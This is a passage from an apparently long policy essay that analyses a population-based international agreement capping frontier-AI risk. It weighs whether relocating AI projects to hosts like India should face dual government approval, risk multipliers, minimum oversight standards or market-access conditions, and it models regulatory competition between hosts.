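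Suppose the common assessor reviews Indian oversight and counts each relocated project as 22.5 units instead of 15. The three projects then use 67.5 of India's 178 units, and India has room for seven projects in all. The ledger is now accurate, which protects the budget, but the world's true total is still 97.5 units, as it was when the ledger was wrong. Someone other than the assessor therefore needs the power to refuse a dangerous project, even when its risk is correctly assessed.

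### Approval by both governments

A treaty could give that power to two governments, by requiring a relocated project to have the consent of its home state and its host state. Suppose a project has become dangerous, India would stop it with a probability of 10 percent and the United States with a probability of 20 percent. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them stops it is

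$$1-(0.9\times0.8)=0.28.$$

That is nearly three times as good as relying on India alone, but the two governments' decisions may not be independent. If both read the same testing laboratory's report, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Each may also assume that the other has checked. And the American government has a reason to approve too easily, because American shareholders would earn the profits while the risk counted against India's share.

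Heim and colleagues suggest how a home government could monitor a project abroad. They want compute providers, the companies that own or rent out data centres, to secure the models, keep records, verify what customers are doing and, if necessary, cut them off. A provider can probably tell from its billing and technical data whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the customer has used. But it can't yet tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test without seeing the customer's code and data. So if an American provider owned the Indian site, Washington could learn from the provider's records that a run had started without approval, but not whether the run was safe. Washington might not get any information if an Indian company owned the site.

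India would object that the rule gives the United States a veto over India's own share. It does, but Washington already has an informal veto because it can stop chip shipments at any time and for any reason. A rule that allowed refusal only on safety grounds, within a deadline and with published reasons, might leave India with more freedom than it has now. That would require the United States to give up using export controls for the same purpose, which seems unlikely.

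### A risk multiplier

A risk multiplier increases the risk counted against a host's share when oversight of a project is weak. If the multiplier is 2, a project with an assessed risk of 15 units uses 30 units of its host's share. The table shows how many such projects the three populous candidates could host.

| Multiplier | Cost of a 15-unit project | India | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
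| 1 | 15 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 22.5 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The multiplier's main attraction is that it keeps total risk within the budget even when every state uses its full share, provided the multiplier is at least as large as the factor by which weak oversight raises true risk. It also rewards improvement, since a state that builds a good regulator gets a lower multiplier and more room within its share.

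The multiplier has the least effect on India, the state most likely to host, which could still take all three American projects at any multiplier up to about 3.9. If India improved its oversight enough to lower its multiplier from 2 to 1, it would gain six places that no American developer needs. Nigeria would have a much stronger incentive to improve its oversight, because it misses a place by less than one unit at a multiplier of 2, but it is also the state least able to attract a project.

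Somebody would have to measure oversight to set the number. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) shows what such a measure might look like. It grades governments on their rules for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in tiers from S (highest) to D (lowest). The top tier requires rules, permissions, oversight, traceability and some regulatory action. Tier A requires specific rules, a requirement for either permission or oversight, and some regulatory action. The index's section on cross-border enforcement relies on public searches, which can show that a law exists but reveal much less about whether inspectors know how to examine a model.

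A government could therefore lower its multiplier by passing laws that nobody enforces. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article on rules that rely on poor proxies, gives an example from arms control. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, so they were never legally "in orbit". The two governments did not agree on a better definition until 1979. A multiplier based on a checklist would invite similar evasion. It would be harder to cheat if it were based on inspectors' results, such as how many planted faults they found in a test.

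The most serious objection to a multiplier is that it undoes the equality of the shares. Under the formula, a Nigerian has the same claim as an American, but the multiplier then halves how much development the Nigerian's claim allows. Defenders can answer that a government can change the conduct that determines its multiplier, though not the population that determines its share. That answer is only partly convincing, because good oversight needs money and specialists, and poor countries have less of both. If experts from rich countries also write the test, the multiplier could look like another form of grandfathering.

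Two changes would make the multiplier fairer. A host could earn a lower one by inviting foreign inspectors, so that it wouldn't have to train its own first. The multiplier would also have to apply to every state, including the United States. But if the assessor gave the United States a multiplier of 1.5, each project there would use 22.5 units, the country would have room for only one, and four projects would have to relocate instead of three.

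### Whether hosts would lower their standards

Researchers have worried about competition between regulators since at least 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues asked how governments could avoid "regulatory flight". They thought rules for frontier AI might do more harm than good if companies responded by moving to places where the rules were less demanding. A year later, Heim and colleagues concluded for the same reason that their scheme for compute providers would succeed only if many countries adopted it. Dennis and colleagues listed regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where to operate based on the local rules, as one of four reasons to act internationally.

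Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes states that use their rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to compete, while companies try to capture the regulators. If governments tolerate differences between their rules, companies exploit them, but if each government insists on its own rules, companies have to build separate products for separate markets. Lancieri expects groups of like-minded countries to agree on common rules, though he thinks conflicting interests will make agreement harder.

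In a summary for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the interaction between governments and companies as a game in steps. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies comply or evade. The government then increases enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and in the end a company may leave the market. They think technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so avoided enforcement of European privacy law. In their main current example, the destination is a rich country rather than the poorer one usually imagined. They read the American deregulation of January 2025 as an invitation for AI companies to move to the United States.

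Under an agreement on risk shares, the United States would have more projects than it could keep, so it would have little reason to attract others. States with spare units would compete for projects instead. Suppose India and Indonesia both want the same project, which is worth $6 billion to whichever gets it. Each can choose strict or lax oversight. Lax oversight adds $10 billion to the world's expected harm, spread evenly across its population, so about $1.8 billion falls on Indians and $0.35 billion on Indonesians. If both choose the same standard, each has an even chance of getting the project. Otherwise, the developer chooses the lax one.

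| | Net gain to India, $ billion | Net gain to Indonesia, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 3 | 3 |
| Only India lax | 4.2 | -0.35 |
| Only Indonesia lax | -1.8 | 5.65 |
| Both lax | 1.2 | 2.65 |

India and Indonesia face a prisoner's dilemma. Each is better off with lax rules whatever the other does, so both relax their rules and end up worse off than if both had stayed strict.

The result depends on the developer caring only about oversight. If electricity, chips and units matter more, a lax regulator raises a country's chance of getting the project only a little. While Indonesia stays strict, India gains by relaxing only if its chance rises from 50 percent to more than 71 percent. For Indonesia the threshold is 53 percent, because so little of the harm would fall on its own people. The third premise is therefore more convincing for the smaller hosts than for India. It would also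 become more convincing as more countries acquired sites that a frontier developer could use.

There is some evidence that countries compete for data centres, but much less that they do so by lowering safety standards. India's Press Information Bureau says that countries are competing for large data centres. To attract them, the Indian government proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from Indian data centres. This would reduce India's tax revenue without making any AI model more dangerous.

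Saudi Arabia has proposed going further. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes an April 2025 draft law that would have created "data embassies", private data centres that serve a foreign entity under a foreign country's law. A host that promised not to apply its own law would have trouble stopping a project inside one, so a move there would fail the test for real relocation. But according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, the draft has not become law. It also contained no rules on AI itself, and Saudi Arabia has too few people to host a 15-unit project. The draft shows that a government will consider giving up jurisdiction to attract computing, but it doesn't show that many would.

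### Relocation as an excuse for deregulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that warnings about companies leaving and foreign competition mostly serve to justify weaker rules at home. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety oversight now to win the race for AI and can fix the problems later. He quotes companies that benefit from this belief. OpenAI told the American government that regulatory arbitrage was a danger, and told the British government that companies choose where to train partly by ease of compliance. Anthropic warned that American developers might have to relocate if they couldn't get enough electricity.

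Abiri then argues that good regulation slows companies down much less than they claim. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent with a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision. The median time for an American drug review fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in the most recent period. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. He concedes that badly designed rules can burden companies, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, costs American banks more than $50 billion a year.

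His evidence is weaker on whether good regulation puts a country at a disadvantage against one with none. The sandbox and the drug reforms made an existing approval process faster, so they show only that good regulation beats slow regulation. His Chinese examples are mixed. He says most leading Chinese models cleared their security reviews within weeks, but also that regulators held up Baidu's chatbot for about six months. In frontier AI, a six-month delay could easily be a reason for a developer to go elsewhere.

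Abiri is right that threats to leave are easy to make and that companies have an interest in making them. Governments should be sceptical when a developer says that an inspection regime will drive it abroad. But his argument is about ordinary regulation, where a company could comply and stay. Under the agreement, three of the five developers couldn't both stay and keep their projects unchanged, however reasonable the American rules were. Their motive to move comes from the shortage of units, so better-designed oversight wouldn't remove it.

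### Minimum standards for hosts

If hosts are in a prisoner's dilemma, they should welcome a rule that forces all of them to be strict. In the example, India and Indonesia would each get an expected $3 billion under a common standard and less if both were lax. A treaty could therefore let a state use its share for frontier projects only after it has passed a binding law, trained or hired inspectors, given them the right to enter, and named an official who can halt a project.

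No existing treaty supplies such a standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, and that it covers AI systems in general. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions in the study negotiated or signed it, but none took on a duty aimed at general-purpose models as a result. The study found no relevant rules in South Africa, where the government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026.

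The signatories could enforce a standard by controlling access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes that only developers who submit to oversight should be allowed to accumulate the number of advanced chips that a frontier training run needs. This would cover a developer that moved to a host country with weak rules to avoid oversight, because the condition applies to the company as well as the country.

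Countries that adopt the same rules may still apply them differently. Under the EU's AI Act, member states run their own sandboxes for testing AI. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that developers will choose among them and favour those that look less stringent. This could happen far more easily among India, Indonesia and Nigeria than within the EU, which has one law and a board to coordinate national authorities. The common assessor would therefore have to check each country's inspectors as well as the projects.

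Like the multiplier, a minimum standard would also put weakly governed states at a disadvantage, but a more severe one. The multiplier charges such a state more, while under a minimum standard its people would have an equal share that they couldn't use until the state qualified. Rich states could soften this by paying for the inspectors, and the treaty could require them to do so by a set date.

### Conditions on market access

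Governments can also control which AI models their own people may buy, wherever the developer is based. Anderljung and colleagues thought this was one of the more promising answers to regulatory flight. If a country's rules apply to every model that people there can use, a developer gains little by moving, because it must still follow those rules to serve customers there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some lawyers see the EU AI Act's reach beyond the EU as an attempt to stop developers from escaping the Act by moving the company or the model.

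*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international body that would certify national regulators. Its members could refuse to import AI from countries without a certificate. Similarly, governments already prohibit flights from places that lack certification from the UN's civil aviation agency.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a system that doesn't require governments to agree on detailed rules. Each government licenses private regulators that meet its goals, and companies choose among them. In a hypothetical example about facial recognition, a company gains access to the markets of Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates by passing a single regulator's statistical audits. A developer in India could likewise hire a regulator with American, European and Indian licences. But companies could look for the most lenient regulator, as they might have looked for the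 most lenient country, so governments would need to check that licensed regulators weren't competing on leniency.

Market access rules work better when more of a project's value comes from strict markets. If a project is worth $20 billion and 40 percent of that depends on customers in countries that refuse uncertified models, the developer loses $8 billion by going without a certificate, so it will accept any oversight that costs less. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that developers will always give in, and they think European rules are unlikely to become the world's standard, at least in the short to medium term. Google and Meta left China because they wouldn't accept its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe.

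A condition on market access would also miss much of the risk that the agreement is meant to limit, because a developer that used its model only for its own research would never need a certificate. Governments could close part of this gap by applying the condition to the whole company, so that one uncertified project anywhere would bar all its products. Most frontier developers have a lot of other business to lose, so the threat would be serious. But it might not be credible, because a government would have to take a popular product away from its own citizens over a dispute in another country.

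### How relocation could lower the total

Relocation could also lower total risk, because two governments would be interested in a relocated project instead of one. If Indian inspectors found problems that American ones had missed, true risk could be lower in India than in the United States. With $h=1$ and $m=0.8$, the total after the move is 66 units, compared with 75 if the same five projects had continued at home.

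That comparison is too favorable to relocation, because the agreement doesn't allow all five projects to continue at home unchanged. A move would lower the total below the 40 units from five safer projects only if $m$ is below 0.22. India would then have to eliminate more than three-quarters of the risk that the assessor had found, and no inspector could plausibly do that. A move can't lower the total compared with stopping three projects.

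Hosting could also fund better oversight. A one-off levy of 1 percent on a campus like the one in Abu Dhabi would raise $380 million, several times what India set aside for its whole national AI programme in 2026–27. The American drug regulator offers an encouraging precedent, since a 1992 reform sped up its reviews by letting it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. The precedent is imperfect, because more than half of new drugs now go through some kind of expedited programme, and a regulator that depends on fees may become too friendly with the companies that pay them. India's proposed tax holiday would also give up some of the revenue from hosting in advance.

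The best argument for relocation is that it could persuade more states to join the agreement. At the 2023 AI summit in Britain, a Chinese vice minister said that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI. Governments that believe this are unlikely to sign a treaty that keeps AI development where it is now. The right to host a project gives a populous state something in return for accepting a limit. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests similar inducements, such as access to advanced models or computing power for participating states.

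Populous states might sign without any inducement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* starts with an agreement among the NATO countries and China, and predicts that they would press other states to join because the danger threatens everyone. It says that all states capable of housing frontier development would probably end up as members. But such pressure has worked more often on small states than on India, and if India stayed out, it could host any number of projects to which the agreement's limits wouldn't apply.

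The United States could also leave. Suppose that without relocation, the agreement would collapse with probability $x$ and the world's total would rise to $N$ units. If it survived, the total would be the 40 units from five safer projects. Suppose too that relocation would keep the agreement alive for certain. Relocation then gives the lower expected risk if

$$xN+(1-x)\,40 > 30+45m.$$

If the world would reach 200 units without an agreement and $m$ is 1.5, relocation is safer when the chance of the agreement collapsing exceeds 36 percent. If Indian oversight were as good as the assessor assumed, so that $m$ is 1, the threshold falls to 22 percent. Odds like these are plausible for a treaty that gives China eleven places and the United States two. But the calculation assumes that sending three projects to India would satisfy the United States, and a president willing to abandon the agreement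 over three projects might also refuse to let India control them.
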